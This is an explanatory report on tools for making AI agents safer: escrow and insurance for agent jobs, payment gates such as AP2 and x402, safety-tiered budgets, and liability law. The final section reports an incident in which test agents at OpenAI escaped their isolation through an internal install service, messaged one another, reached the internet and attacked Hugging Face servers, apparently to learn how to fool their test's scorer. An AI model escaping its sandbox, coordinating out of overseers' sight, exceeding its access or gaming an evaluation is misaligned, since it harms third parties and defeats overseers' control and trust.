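In an example in ERC-8183, holding the fee until the work is verified does not protect the client's capital. A client hires an agent to convert tokens, and the contract sends the capital to the operator as soon as the client funds the job. The operator must deposit the converted tokens before submitting the work, but if it never submits, the client recovers only the fee. If the evaluator rejects the work, the contract returns the converted tokens to the operator, and nothing in the example makes the operator return the original capital.

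For these jobs ARS adds an underwriter, which charges the user a premium and may also require collateral from the operator.

Hua and colleagues put some jobs in the wrong category. They class tax filing as risking only the fee, although they also warn that a filing error can lead to penalties and audits. A coding agent can likewise cause an expensive outage without touching its user's money. Giving an agent passwords or permissions can expose a user to as much loss as giving it cash, so it would be better to classify jobs by how much damage the agent could do before anyone checks its work.

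### A $10 currency exchange

Hua and colleagues follow a user named Andy, whose assistant, itself an AI agent, hires another agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars by a deadline. Andy's assistant offers a fee of $0.50, the operator's agent asks for $2, and they settle on $2. Both sides sign a hash of the agreement, so neither can later produce a different version. The job then goes through these steps:

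1. The assistant locks the $2 fee in escrow.
2. The operator's agent asks for the $10. The underwriter approves, with a premium of $0.20 and collateral of $1.
3. Andy pays the premium and the operator locks the collateral.
4. The assistant approves the release of the $10, and so must either Andy or the underwriter. Separate protocols can establish that Andy authorised the job in the first place.
5. The agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt.
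6. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement.

If the work passes, the operator receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it fails, Andy gets the fee back and can file a claim with the receipt as evidence. If the policy covers the failure, the underwriter pays Andy's loss up to the policy's limit.

If the operator refuses to lock the collateral or the underwriter rejects the job, the job stops unless Andy signs an override, which records that he accepts the whole risk. An assistant cannot sign the override on its own authority.

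The table shows each party's gain or loss, assuming that a failure destroys the whole $10, that the policy covers all of it, and that Andy gets his premium back if the operator refuses collateral.

| Outcome | Andy | Operator | Underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −$2.20 | +$2.00 | +$0.20 |
| Covered failure | −$0.20 | −$1.00 | −$8.80 |
| Override, then failure | −$10.00 | $0 | $0 |

The underwriter risks $9 for a $0.20 premium, so it breaks even if about one job in 45 fails. The $1 collateral gives the operator some reason to prevent accidents but would not deter theft. An operator that kept the $10 would forfeit $1 and come out $9 ahead, unless the underwriter could recover the money or the operator had future business to lose.

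### Setting the collateral and the premium

ARS doesn't prescribe prices. For their simulation, Hua and colleagues use a formula in which collateral rises with the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, $\hat{p}$. For a principal of $M$, the collateral is

$$D = \frac{M}{1+e^{-s(\hat{p}-m)}}$$

The midpoint $m$ is the estimated risk at which the operator must cover half the principal. The steepness $s$ controls how sharply the requirement rises around that point. The premium then covers the underwriter's expected loss on the rest, plus a loading $\lambda$ for costs and profit:

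$$\Pi = \hat{p}\,(M-D)(1+\lambda)$$

For a $1,000 job with an estimated failure chance of 0.15, a midpoint of 0.20 and a steepness of 10, the exponent is 0.5, so the collateral is $1{,}000/(1+e^{0.5})$, or about $378. The underwriter bears the remaining $622 of risk. The fair premium is 15 percent of this, about $93, and a 20 percent loading raises it to about $112.

The user pays $112 to avoid an average loss of $150. This is a bargain only because the operator bears part of the risk, forfeiting an average of $57 a job. The operator will probably try to recover some of that through a higher fee.

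With these settings, the premium falls once the estimated risk gets much above 20 percent. A job with a 40 percent chance of failure needs $881 of collateral, so its fair premium is only about $48. A low premium can therefore mean that the agent is safe, or that it is risky and its operator has put up most of the money.

The formula also sets the lowest collateral for the operators with the best records. That makes sense for accidents, but a trusted operator could still steal the full $1,000. In Gatta and colleagues' model of reputation, a good record can increase the temptation to cheat. To deter theft, the underwriter would have to base the collateral on what the operator could take, as AgentCity does.

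### The 5,000-job simulation

Hua and colleagues tested the design on 5,000 simulated jobs. The principal averages about $112, and the chance of failure varies between operators and averages 15 percent. Each user sees a sample of an operator's past jobs, 100 by default, and buys cover if the expected loss exceeds the premium. The chance that an operator posts collateral falls from 90 percent when the requirement is negligible to 10 percent when it equals the principal. If the operator refuses, the user goes ahead without cover half the time and otherwise cancels.

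If the user wants cover for the $1,000 job above, these rules give a 60 percent chance that the job runs with cover, a 20 percent chance that it runs without cover, and a 20 percent chance that it never runs.

As the loading rises from 0 to 100 percent, the share of jobs with cover falls from 44.6 to 12.6 percent, and the reduction in users' losses falls from 61 to 24 percent. Under the pricing formula, a user who knows the true risk of the $1,000 job will accept a loading of up to about 61 percent. At a loading of 100 percent, such a user buys cover only when the operator's collateral exceeds half the principal, so only the riskier jobs stay insured.

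The reported reductions overstate the benefit to users, because the simulation does not count premiums as a loss. At zero loading, meaning no markup over expected claims, users as a group can expect to get back in payouts what they pay in premiums. Their average gain comes from the operators' collateral and from the jobs that never run. Insurance is still valuable to someone who would rather lose $112 for certain than risk losing $1,000.

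With zero loading, the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. Hua and colleagues conclude that the fair premium can't cover unusually large losses, but a simpler explanation may be chance. With accurate estimates, a fair premium breaks even on average, so an underwriter that starts with no money has roughly an even chance of finishing below zero. By a rough calculation, chance alone would move the final balance by about $2,000 in either direction. The underwriter made a profit at every loading from 10 percent up, with the highest balance, $9,431, at 60 percent. An actual underwriter would need a loading and enough capital to survive a run of losses.

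### Why underestimating risk is popular and ruinous

The $1,000 job has a true failure chance of 15 percent in every column below, and the premiums include a 20 percent loading. An underwriter that misses half the risk will estimate the chance at 7.5 percent. One that catches all of it, but also raises false alarms in about 10 percent of the cases where nothing would go wrong, will estimate 23.5 percent.

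| | Estimate too low (7.5%) | Correct (15%) | Too high (23.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | $223 | $378 | $587 |
| Premium | $70 | $112 | $117 |
| Chance that the operator posts collateral | 72% | 60% | 43% |
| User's average gain from cover | $80 | $38 | $33 |
| Underwriter's average result per covered job | −$47 | +$19 | +$55 |

The low estimate lowers the user's premium and the operator's collateral, so both parties are more willing to take part. The underwriter then loses an average of $47 per job. The high estimate hardly changes the premium but adds $209 to the collateral, which drives operators away.

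In the simulation's extreme case, the underwriter misses every risk. It estimates the risk at zero and charges nothing for cover, so the covered share rises to 82 percent, and the underwriter finishes $67,483 in debt. Customer growth is therefore a poor sign of an underwriter's financial health, since the worst underwriter in the simulation had the most customers.

Users' losses fell by up to 91 percent when underwriters missed most risks, but only because the simulation counts every claim as paid, even when the underwriter has run out of money. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Hua describes the protection under ARS as "deterministic, not probabilistic". That is true only while the underwriter can pay. ARS makes a locked reserve for paying claims optional, and users would be wise to insist on one.

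### How far to trust the results

Hua and colleagues say the simulation is a stress test and is not meant to match real failure rates. They chose all the rates, including the 15 percent average failure rate and the operators' willingness to post collateral. Three of the seven authors work for t54.ai or Virtuals, the two firms with a stake in agent payments.

The simulation's main weakness for studying safety is that an operator's chance of failure never changes. If the operator of the $1,000 job cut failures from 15 to 10 percent and the underwriter recognised the improvement, the collateral would fall to $269 and the average forfeiture would fall from $57 to $27 a job. The operator would therefore gain from any fix that cost less than about $30 a job. This incentive is the best argument that ARS could make agents safer, but the simulation cannot test it.

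Failures do fall in the simulation, but only because some jobs never run. The paper is inconsistent about the size of this reduction. It describes the reduction as highest, at about 19 percent, when the underwriter makes few errors of either kind, but then gives 40 to 42 percent for an underwriter that raises many false alarms. The simulation's rules suggest that the larger figure is right and the word "highest" is wrong. When an underwriter flags every job as risky, it demands nearly full collateral, 90 percent of operators refuse, and users cancel half of those jobs. About 45 percent of all jobs therefore never run, and most of them would have succeeded.

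The simulated users also have better information than real ones because they see genuine past results, with some noise. On the Base blockchain, Xiong and colleagues found 770 agent ratings that claimed proof of payment, and 93 percent of them came from reviewers flagged as possible false identities. The share was the same for ratings without that claim. An underwriter would do better to rely on the settlement records of jobs it has covered itself.

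Failures in the simulation are also independent of one another, but many real agents run on the same few models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that when a shared model fails, every customer using it may have a claim at the same time. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that adding more customers doesn't remove this risk.

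If the underwriter covers 1,000 of these $1,000 jobs, it collects about $112,000 and expects to pay out about $93,000. If failures are independent, its chance of losing money is below 1 percent. But if a faulty model update makes half the jobs fail together, it pays out $311,000 and loses about $199,000, more than ten times its expected profit on a normal batch. Limiting the number of covered jobs that run on any one model would reduce this risk.

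### Losses that nobody covers

ARS covers only the operator's failures, so users can still lose money in other ways. If Andy's assistant mistakenly asked for Australian dollars and the operator carried out the order correctly, Andy would have no claim. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposal from the company Evolutionairy AI, makes this point about agent payments generally. It adds that escrow and underwriting both depend on someone else deciding whether the agent did what it promised, so if the evaluator is wrong, the payment will be wrong too.

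Like any private contract, the agreement also protects only its parties. If an agent that sends a dental practice's appointment reminders leaks patients' records, the practice can recover its fee, but the agreement doesn't compensate the patients. The problem is worse when the harm benefits the user. If an agent wins customers for the practice by posting false reviews of a competitor, the practice has no reason to reject the work, and the competitor can't file a claim under the agreement.

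Some harms have no agreed price. Hua and colleagues list biased output, defamation, loss of privacy and psychological harm, and leave how to value them to future research. A contract can partly avoid the problem by fixing a sum in advance, such as $500 for each patient record the agent discloses. The parties then need to prove only that the disclosure happened. But the $500 goes to the patient only if the practice and the operator write that into the agreement, and the patient usually has no part in negotiating it.

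## Controlling payments that agents make

Escrow holds back what an operator earns, whereas a payment gate limits what its agent can spend. A gate can easily block the $3,000 glove order, but it can't as easily enforce a security test, because a charge doesn't show whether the agent passed.

### Five places to stop a payment

A payment passes through several parties and systems, any of which could block it. Two of those in the table are less familiar. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, stores the user's card details and releases them for a purchase. A token contract is the program that records who owns a digital currency and carries out transfers.

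| Where | Who sets the rule | What they can see | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's wallet | The wallet's owner or the operator | Amount, recipient and running total | Change the rule, or use another wallet |
| Credential provider | The user and the provider | Amount, payee and payment method | Pay with a method the provider doesn't control |
| Merchant | The user and the merchant | Items and price | Buy from a merchant that skips the check |
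| Card network or bank | The network, the bank and regulators | Amount, merchant and past charges | Pay outside the card system |
| Token contract | The token's issuer or the contract's author | Addresses, amounts and public blockchain records | Pay with another token |

The easiest place to start controlling an agent's payments is its wallet. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, lets owners cap an agent's transfers per transaction, day, week and month. Circle emails a code to confirm any change to the caps, so the owner should use an inbox that the agent can't read. The caps don't restrict which blockchain programs the agent uses, and Circle recommends adding a list of permitted ones. But wallet limits protect only the wallet's owner, who can raise them if they want the agent to do something harmful to others.

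The merchant sees the most detail but has little reason to object, since it profits from selling $3,000 worth of gloves. A bank has more reason to refuse a suspicious charge, but it usually sees only the merchant and the total.

### A purchase under AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its login standards. The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two mandates for each purchase. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate, which covers the items, and the companies that handle the money verify the payment mandate. If the user won't be there to approve the final order, both mandates start out "open", meaning they contain limits instead of a specific order.

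Suppose the practice manager wants ten boxes of gloves for at most $500. Under the procedure in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts open mandates that name the gloves, the quantity, two acceptable suppliers and the $500 limit.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, shows the mandates to the manager. She confirms with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. The mandates include the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
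3. The manager leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the supplier sends back a signed copy of the order.
4. The agent creates "closed" mandates for that exact order and signs them.
5. The credential provider compares the payment mandate with the manager's limits and, if it complies, issues a payment token for the purchase.
6. The supplier compares the order with the checkout mandate and requests payment.
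7. The supplier's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order, and the agent receives signed receipts.

If the agent chooses the $3,000 bulk offer, the credential provider refuses at step 5 because the price is too high. The supplier should also refuse at step 6 because the quantity is wrong. Either can instead send the order back to the manager for direct approval, which is the approval step the practice wanted.

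Splitting the purchase into six $500 orders should fail too, because an open mandate covers one order unless the manager allows repeats, in which case a budget can cap the total. However, the specification makes the shopping agent responsible for not reusing a mandate, even though it also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a careful credential provider would keep its own record of used mandates.

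The signed records make disputes easier to settle. The supplier, the credential provider and the payment processor can each hold part of the evidence, so an operator can't erase it by editing its own log. But AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep the records or who decides disputes.

The evidence is weaker in a version of AP2 where the agent's provider signs the mandates instead of the user, because the signature then proves only that the provider recorded an approval. If the provider also operates the agent, it has a conflict of interest much like that of the cheating host in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' experiment. The practice would do better to require a signature from the manager's own device.

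Programs could misread even the $500 limit. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires limits on single payments to be in whole cents, but one of its examples sets a maximum of "100.50". If one program wrote the limit in cents and another read it as dollars, $500 would become $50,000.

A merchant may also not support AP2. In Google's shopping protocol, UCP, mandates apply only if both the merchant and the shopping platform have adopted them. Security studies have found weaknesses in both AP2 and x402, so neither should be the only safeguard for large payments.

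### A payment under x402

x402 lets software pay for web services, usually in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value such as one dollar. Its name comes from 402, the code that a web server sends for "Payment Required".

Suppose the purchasing agent wants a 30-cent report on glove prices. *How x402 Works*, by Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that launched the protocol, describes the steps. The agent requests the report, and the server replies with code 402 and its payment terms. The agent signs a payment with its wallet and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server checks the payment, prepares the report and submits the payment to a blockchain. Once the blockchain confirms the payment, the server delivers the report with a receipt.

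The server can have an outside service, called a "facilitator", check and submit the payment. According to Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, the facilitator never holds the money.

These steps don't show who the user is or what the user wanted. The server confirms that the wallet signed a valid payment, but it doesn't have to manage clients' identities, according to Coinbase's documentation. The agent can't inspect the report before paying, and the steps include no way to dispute the purchase afterwards. A developer can add evidence of the user's consent by combining the protocols, and AP2's documentation includes an example that uses x402 for the payment.

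Without mandates, the main protection against overspending is the wallet's own limits, which need to cap the running total. OSS Korea's *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026), a conference presentation, reports 75.41 million x402 transactions worth $24.24 million over 30 days, or about 32 cents each. At that average, an agent could spend $3,000 in about 9,300 payments without reaching a $500 per-payment limit.

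Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* describes a hosted service that verifies and settles payments for sellers and declines those involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses. It costs a tenth of a cent per blockchain transaction after the first 1,000 each month. Sellers can avoid the screening by verifying and settling payments themselves.

### Card networks and disputed charges

Visa and Mastercard control access to millions of merchants, so their requirements could matter more than those of any new protocol. Mastercard's Agent Pay programme, announced in April 2025, registers agents before they pay and gives them tokens in place of card numbers. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which dates from October 2025, has approved agents sign their requests so that merchants can tell them apart from other automated traffic.

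These rules are still developing. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International announced a "Know-Your-Agent" framework for recognising trusted agents, with each company keeping its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card standards, has released a draft framework for agent payments for comment. The draft would let the companies that handle a card payment see what the consumer authorised, which they don't routinely share today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

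Existing rules for disputed charges assume that a person made the purchase. If a thief uses a stolen card number online, the merchant usually bears the loss, but the bank usually bears it if it verified the buyer's identity. The merchant also normally pays if the goods never arrive. A cardholder who ordered the wrong thing has no general right to get the money back.

An agent's mistake doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. US law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but that limit doesn't cover a charge by someone who had the cardholder's actual, implied or apparent authority. The practice gave its agent access to the card, so the supplier could argue that the agent appeared to have authority to buy the gloves. A mandate with a $500 limit would be good evidence against that argument, but if the manager signed a mandate with no limit, it would help the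 supplier.

In all these cases, the cardholder, the merchant or a bank bears the loss. None of them runs the agent, so card disputes alone give the software firm little reason to fix it. The practice would have to recover the money from the firm under their contract or through the courts.

### What the gates check

A payment gate can check whether the user authorised a payment, whether the payment is lawful, and whether the agent meets a safety requirement. A payment can pass some of these checks and fail others. Suppose the agent buys $400 worth of gloves from a reputable supplier, within the manager's limits, but its operator skipped the security test for the agent's current version. The payment is authorised and lawful, but the agent does not meet the safety requirement.

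Most of the gates in use, including Coinbase's wallet for agents, check only whether a payment is authorised, whether it is lawful, or both. The Paypers' *Coinbase launches agentic wallets for autonomous AI agents* describes the wallet's transaction screening and its limits per session and per transaction. The wallet also keeps its cryptographic keys separate from the model's prompts.

| Gate | Did the user authorise it? | Is it lawful? | Does the agent meet a safety requirement? |
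|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandates | Checks the user's conditions | No check | No check |
| Circle's transfer limits | Checks spending caps | No check | No check |
| Coinbase's facilitator | Checks only that the wallet signed | Screens addresses | No check |
| Coinbase's agent wallet | Checks spending limits | Screens transactions | No check |

AP2's standard conditions cover merchants, items, payment methods, amounts, budgets, dates and how often the agent may pay. None covers the agent's testing or security. Spending limits make an agent safer for its user by capping the loss from a mistake, but they don't show whether a mistake is likely.

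This is partly because authorisation and lawfulness are easier to check than safety. A program can compare $400 with a $500 limit, or look up an address on a sanctions list, but it can't measure an agent's safety just before a payment. It has to rely on an earlier test, which somebody has to pay for.

Developers can add a safety check to the existing protocols. AP2 lets them define new conditions, as long as they specify a name, data format and evaluation method for each. A condition could require a current security certificate for the agent whose key appears in the mandate, and the credential provider would refuse payment without one. Version 2 of x402 lets developers run their own code before or after a payment. But anyone who adds a check voluntarily can remove it, so a credential provider, bank or regulator would have to make it compulsory.

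### A limit set by the weakest score

The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy, Baxi's proposal, links an agent's permissions to safety tests. At the lowest level, an agent can do only small, pre-approved tasks. Higher levels let it negotiate contracts, hire other agents and eventually modify itself, with a larger budget at each step.

Three scores determine the agent's level. The first is for following instructions, the second for resisting made-up claims, and the third for responding to arguments about ethical dilemmas. If functions $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ convert the scores $C$, $E$ and $A$ into levels, the agent's overall level is

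$$k = \min\big(g_1(C),\; g_2(E),\; g_3(A)\big)$$

This is a weakest-link rule, so a high score on one test can't make up for a low score on another. Baxi justifies the rule by reporting that scores on the different tests are almost uncorrelated.

The proposal leaves the thresholds and budgets to experiment, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose scores of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.85 allow budgets of $500, $5,000 and $50,000. The purchasing agent scores 0.92 for instructions, 0.88 for made-up claims and 0.78 for ethical arguments. Its weakest score determines its budget, so it gets $5,000 rather than the $50,000 that its average of 0.86 would allow.

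If the scores fade by 1 percent a week, as in the earlier example, the 0.78 falls below 0.75 after about four weeks, and the budget drops to $500 unless the agent passes the tests again. To get the $50,000 budget, an operator would have to raise the ethics score to 0.85, and slightly above that to avoid losing the budget immediately. Improving the other two scores would not help at this point.

The weakest-link rule is cautious, but it can penalize qualified agents for measurement errors. If each of the three tests wrongly fails a qualified agent 10 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the agent passes all three only 73 percent of the time.

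At each time step, the chance of a random re-test is

$$1-e^{-\mu s}$$

where $s$ is the time since the last audit and $\mu$ sets how fast the chance rises. The result depends heavily on the length of a time step, which the proposal does not fix. With $\mu$ at 0.02 a week, an agent has an 18 percent chance of at least one re-test in four weeks if the system draws once a week, but 69 percent if it draws every day.

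Baxi proves three theorems about the system, but they support less than they seem to. The first is that an agent's exposure never exceeds the budget for its level. Exposure means the total penalties in the agent's current contracts, not the harm it could do, so an agent with a $500 budget could still leak patient records worth millions. The theorem also holds only if the system cancels contracts when an agent loses a level. If the purchasing agent holds $4,000 in contracts when its budget drops to $500, refusing new ones won't bring it back under the limit.

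The second theorem is that operators gain more from improving test scores than from improving capability. It assumes that every level offers work, that higher levels pay more and that fewer agents qualify for them. The profit formula also leaves out the cost of improving a score, and assumes that more capable agents don't win more work within a level. If reaching the next level costs $20,000 and brings in $15,000, a sensible operator will stay at its current level. Baxi acknowledges that the incentive weakens if most of the work is at the lowest level or too many agents reach the top.

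The third theorem, that average safety never falls as the economy grows, is wrong under the paper's definition. Average safety is the average of all agents' weakest scores, weighted by exposure. Suppose the only agent has a weakest score of 0.90 and $5,000 of exposure, and a newcomer with a weakest score of 0.60 and $500 of exposure joins. The average falls to about 0.87. The proof shows that the newcomer adds a positive amount to the total, but the average can still fall.

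The tests may also measure the wrong thing. The ethics test includes invented pressure from institutions, and an agent scores zero unless it changes its position or becomes less confident during the conversation. A purchasing agent shouldn't abandon its $500 rule because someone invents an order from head office, though open-mindedness may be good in an ethical discussion. In Baxi's earlier experiments, GPT-5 showed some of the best reasoning but scored 0.458 on this test, so it couldn't spend anything under the thresholds above.

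### Building a check into the transfer

A good safety score doesn't stop a payment unless something enforces it. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) demonstrates a way to build a check into the transfer itself. See and Tan work for Singapore's central bank and the country's media and technology regulator, but the paper gives only their own views.

In this design, the buyer's agent signs a payment, and a smart contract called a "policy wrapper" checks it against a set of rules before any money reaches the seller. The contract returns pass, fail or pending, and a pass releases the payment immediately. It records the result on the blockchain, so an auditor can later see which checks the payment went through. The checks run in ordinary code, so a manipulated agent can't use persuasion to get past them.

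See and Tan give two examples, a sanctions check and a check on the source of the buyer's money. In the second, the payment is large enough to require proof of the source, so the wrapper returns "pending". Another agent proposes paying part of the sum immediately and putting the rest in escrow until the buyer provides the proof. This lets the sale proceed, but if the proof never arrives, the seller has already received the first part. For a safety check, holding the whole payment would be better.

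A wrapper could check safety by looking up the agent's wallet address in a register of certificates. A valid certificate would pass the check and a revoked one would fail. If the certificate had expired, the wrapper would hold the payment until the agent passed a new test. The dental practice could use this check to enforce the security test without reading the software firm's records.

The contract can identify an agent's address but not the software behind it, so an operator could certify one agent and then give its wallet to another. Some chips can produce a signed statement of which program they are running, which would help if the operator runs the model itself. It would help less if the operator rents the model from a developer, because the developer would have to provide the statement. The demonstration doesn't address this problem, and it reports no error rates or costs.

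### When a payment gate prevents harm

A gate reduces harm only if the harmful act needs a payment, the payment has to go through the gate, and the check stops unsafe agents. Falling short on any of these weakens the whole scheme. If $a$ is the share of expected harm that depends on a payment, $b$ the share of that harm whose payments go through the gate, and $c$ the share of those that the check stops, then

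$$\text{share of harm prevented} = a \times b \times c$$

Suppose 80 percent of the expected harm from a purchasing agent depends on payments, 90 percent of that harm depends on payments that go through the gate, and the check stops 70 percent of the harm from those payments. The gate then prevents about half of the total expected harm. For an agent that mainly handles patient records, perhaps only 5 percent of the expected harm depends on payments, so the same gate prevents about 3 percent of the total.

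How easily an operator can avoid the gate depends on what its agent buys. An agent buying from a dental supplier that accepts only cards and bank transfers has few alternatives. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that regulated finance requires identity checks and an account, while decentralised finance (financial services that run on blockchains) already lets software-controlled wallets trade without either. An agent that buys data or computing power from sellers that take stablecoins can switch to a new wallet for almost nothing, which many operators would find tempting if a safety certificate cost $10,000.

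An uncertified agent could also ask a certified one to pay on its behalf. Baxi's proposal tries to prevent this by requiring every agent in a chain of delegation to qualify for the task, and by making the delegating agent liable for failures. This works only if the system can identify every agent in the chain, and a card network or token contract can normally identify only the one that pays.

The larger problem is that agents can cause harm without paying for anything. OpenAI's agent apparently bought nothing when it broke into the Medicare portal, so a spending limit wouldn't have stopped it. An agent can also leak patient records, post false reviews or delete a company's files using only the access it already has. If someone sells the stolen records, a check on incoming payments might detect the sale, but it can't undo the leak.

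A gate can still discourage these harms indirectly if its certificate covers more than payments. A purchasing agent that can't pay is useless, so its operator would have a strong reason to pass a required test for data leaks. An agent that only sends appointment reminders doesn't need to pay anyone, so its operator could ignore the gate. Limiting which patient records that agent can open would be more useful.

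## Assigning liability when an agent causes harm

The main advantage of liability over deposits and escrow is that it protects people who never signed a contract. If an agent that sends appointment reminders leaks a dental practice's patient records, there may be no payment to block, and the patients usually have no claim on the operator's deposit, but they can still sue.

The patients can't sue the agent, because the law treats an AI system as property, with no rights or duties (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*). They have to find a person or company behind it. Roman law faced a similar problem with enslaved people who traded using funds that their masters let them manage. A master who had ordered a deal owed the creditor the full debt. Otherwise, he owed at most the value of the fund. The fund worked much like an operator's deposit, except that a modern court can also order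 payment from the operator's other assets.

### What the victim has to prove

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises what negligence requires in American law. The patients must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the leak, that the harm was closely enough connected to the failure, and that they suffered damage. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care for software developers. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so the practice would normally recover its $2,500 for the gloves under its contract.

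An article summarised in The ALI Adviser proposes lowering both obstacles. Courts would recognise a duty to prevent economic and emotional harm when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as theft or deceit. The victim could also get the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

Under product liability, the victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The defect can be in the design, in the warnings, or in a single faulty copy. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours this approach because it focuses on the product itself. In practice, many American courts ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, so much of the dispute is again about whether the maker took reasonable care. Whether software counts as a product is also unsettled.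 An influential American summary of the law covers mainly tangible goods, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over the design of its app.

Strict liability in its purest form requires only proof that the activity caused the harm. American courts reserve it mostly for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro argues for adding advanced AI to that group. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) instead favor different rules for different uses and harms in *Untangling AI Liability*. That seems sensible, since a mistaken glove order and a cyberattack have little in common except that AI caused them.

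### How the rules change incentives

In the glove example, an approval step costs the operator $50 a year per customer and cuts expected losses from $100 to $25. Under strict liability, the operator pays $75 in total with the step and $100 without it. Under negligence, if a court considers the step reasonable care, the operator pays $50 with it and $100 without it, so the operator installs the step under either rule.

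The rules differ in who pays the remaining $25. Under strict liability the operator pays, which gives it a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to demand. Under negligence the loss stays with the practice, so the practice has more reason to check its card statement.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives a qualified defence of negligence liability for the large general-purpose models that agents run on. One reason is that a developer that pays for all the harm its model does, while others get part of the benefit for free, may release too little. But negligence works only for precautions a court can assess. A jury can tell that an approval step was missing, but would struggle to decide whether a developer should have spent another $50 million on safety research. Strict liability leaves that decision to the developer, which knows more about the risk, so it looks better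 suited to the most dangerous models.

It also matters whether the developer or the operator pays. Suppose one model runs purchasing agents for 40,000 practices, and a $500,000 change to the model would cut each practice's chance of a $2,500 loss from 4 to 3 percent a year. The change would save $1 million a year, but only the developer can make it. If operators bear all the losses, the developer will make the change only if it expects to win customers or charge more.

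### Contracts that shift the loss

Developers and operators can agree in advance how to divide losses. A developer might cap what it owes an operator at one year's fees, or require the operator to reimburse it for claims by others (indemnification). If the operator pays $10,000 a year for the model and a flaw in the model causes a leak that costs the operator $2 million, the cap leaves the operator with $1.99 million of the loss.

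Neither term binds the patients, because they didn't agree to it. They can sue the developer for the full $2 million if they can prove their case. The developer can then demand reimbursement from the operator, but an operator with $100,000 can't pay most of it. An indemnity from a judgment-proof company gives the developer little protection, so developers have good reason to check their customers' finances.

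These terms can also weaken safety. A developer that owes its operators at most $10,000 each will spend too little on fixing the model unless victims regularly sue it directly. A better contract would make each party pay for the failures it can prevent. The developer would pay for flaws in the model, and the operator for a missing approval step.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in applying product liability to AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can presume either the defect or the link when, for example, the company withholds evidence or technical complexity makes proof excessively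 difficult. Companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive.

But only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. So the dental practice couldn't recover the cost of the gloves. Its patients couldn't claim for the loss of privacy alone, though European data-protection law might help them.

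A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases. It included a presumption that a company's breach of certain duties had caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely, so fault-based claims still depend on each country's law.

In the United States, liability is mainly governed by state law. Nguyen and colleagues report that no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products. Two Senate bills from 2025 take very different approaches. The AI LEAD Act would let victims bring federal product liability claims against developers. The RISE Act would protect developers from some claims that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, provided the developers had published enough technical information about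 those models.

Some states have passed narrower laws. California's AB 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously (Yao 2026, *Acting with AI*). The company can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Only the attorney general can seek fines, which reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also sets safety duties for frontier developers. Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and the companies that use their systems, but only in discrimination cases involving certain automated decisions.

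*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislatures should do less, because general rules about harm and fraud already fit new technology, while statutes written for a particular technology become outdated and favour large companies. The events of July 2026 are a good test of that view.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models had weaker safeguards than the company's public products and ran on isolated virtual computers. Agents got around the isolation through an internal service for installing software, which they used to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Other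 agents then exploited unknown flaws in the platform and ran commands on dozens of its servers.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the extra check they expected.

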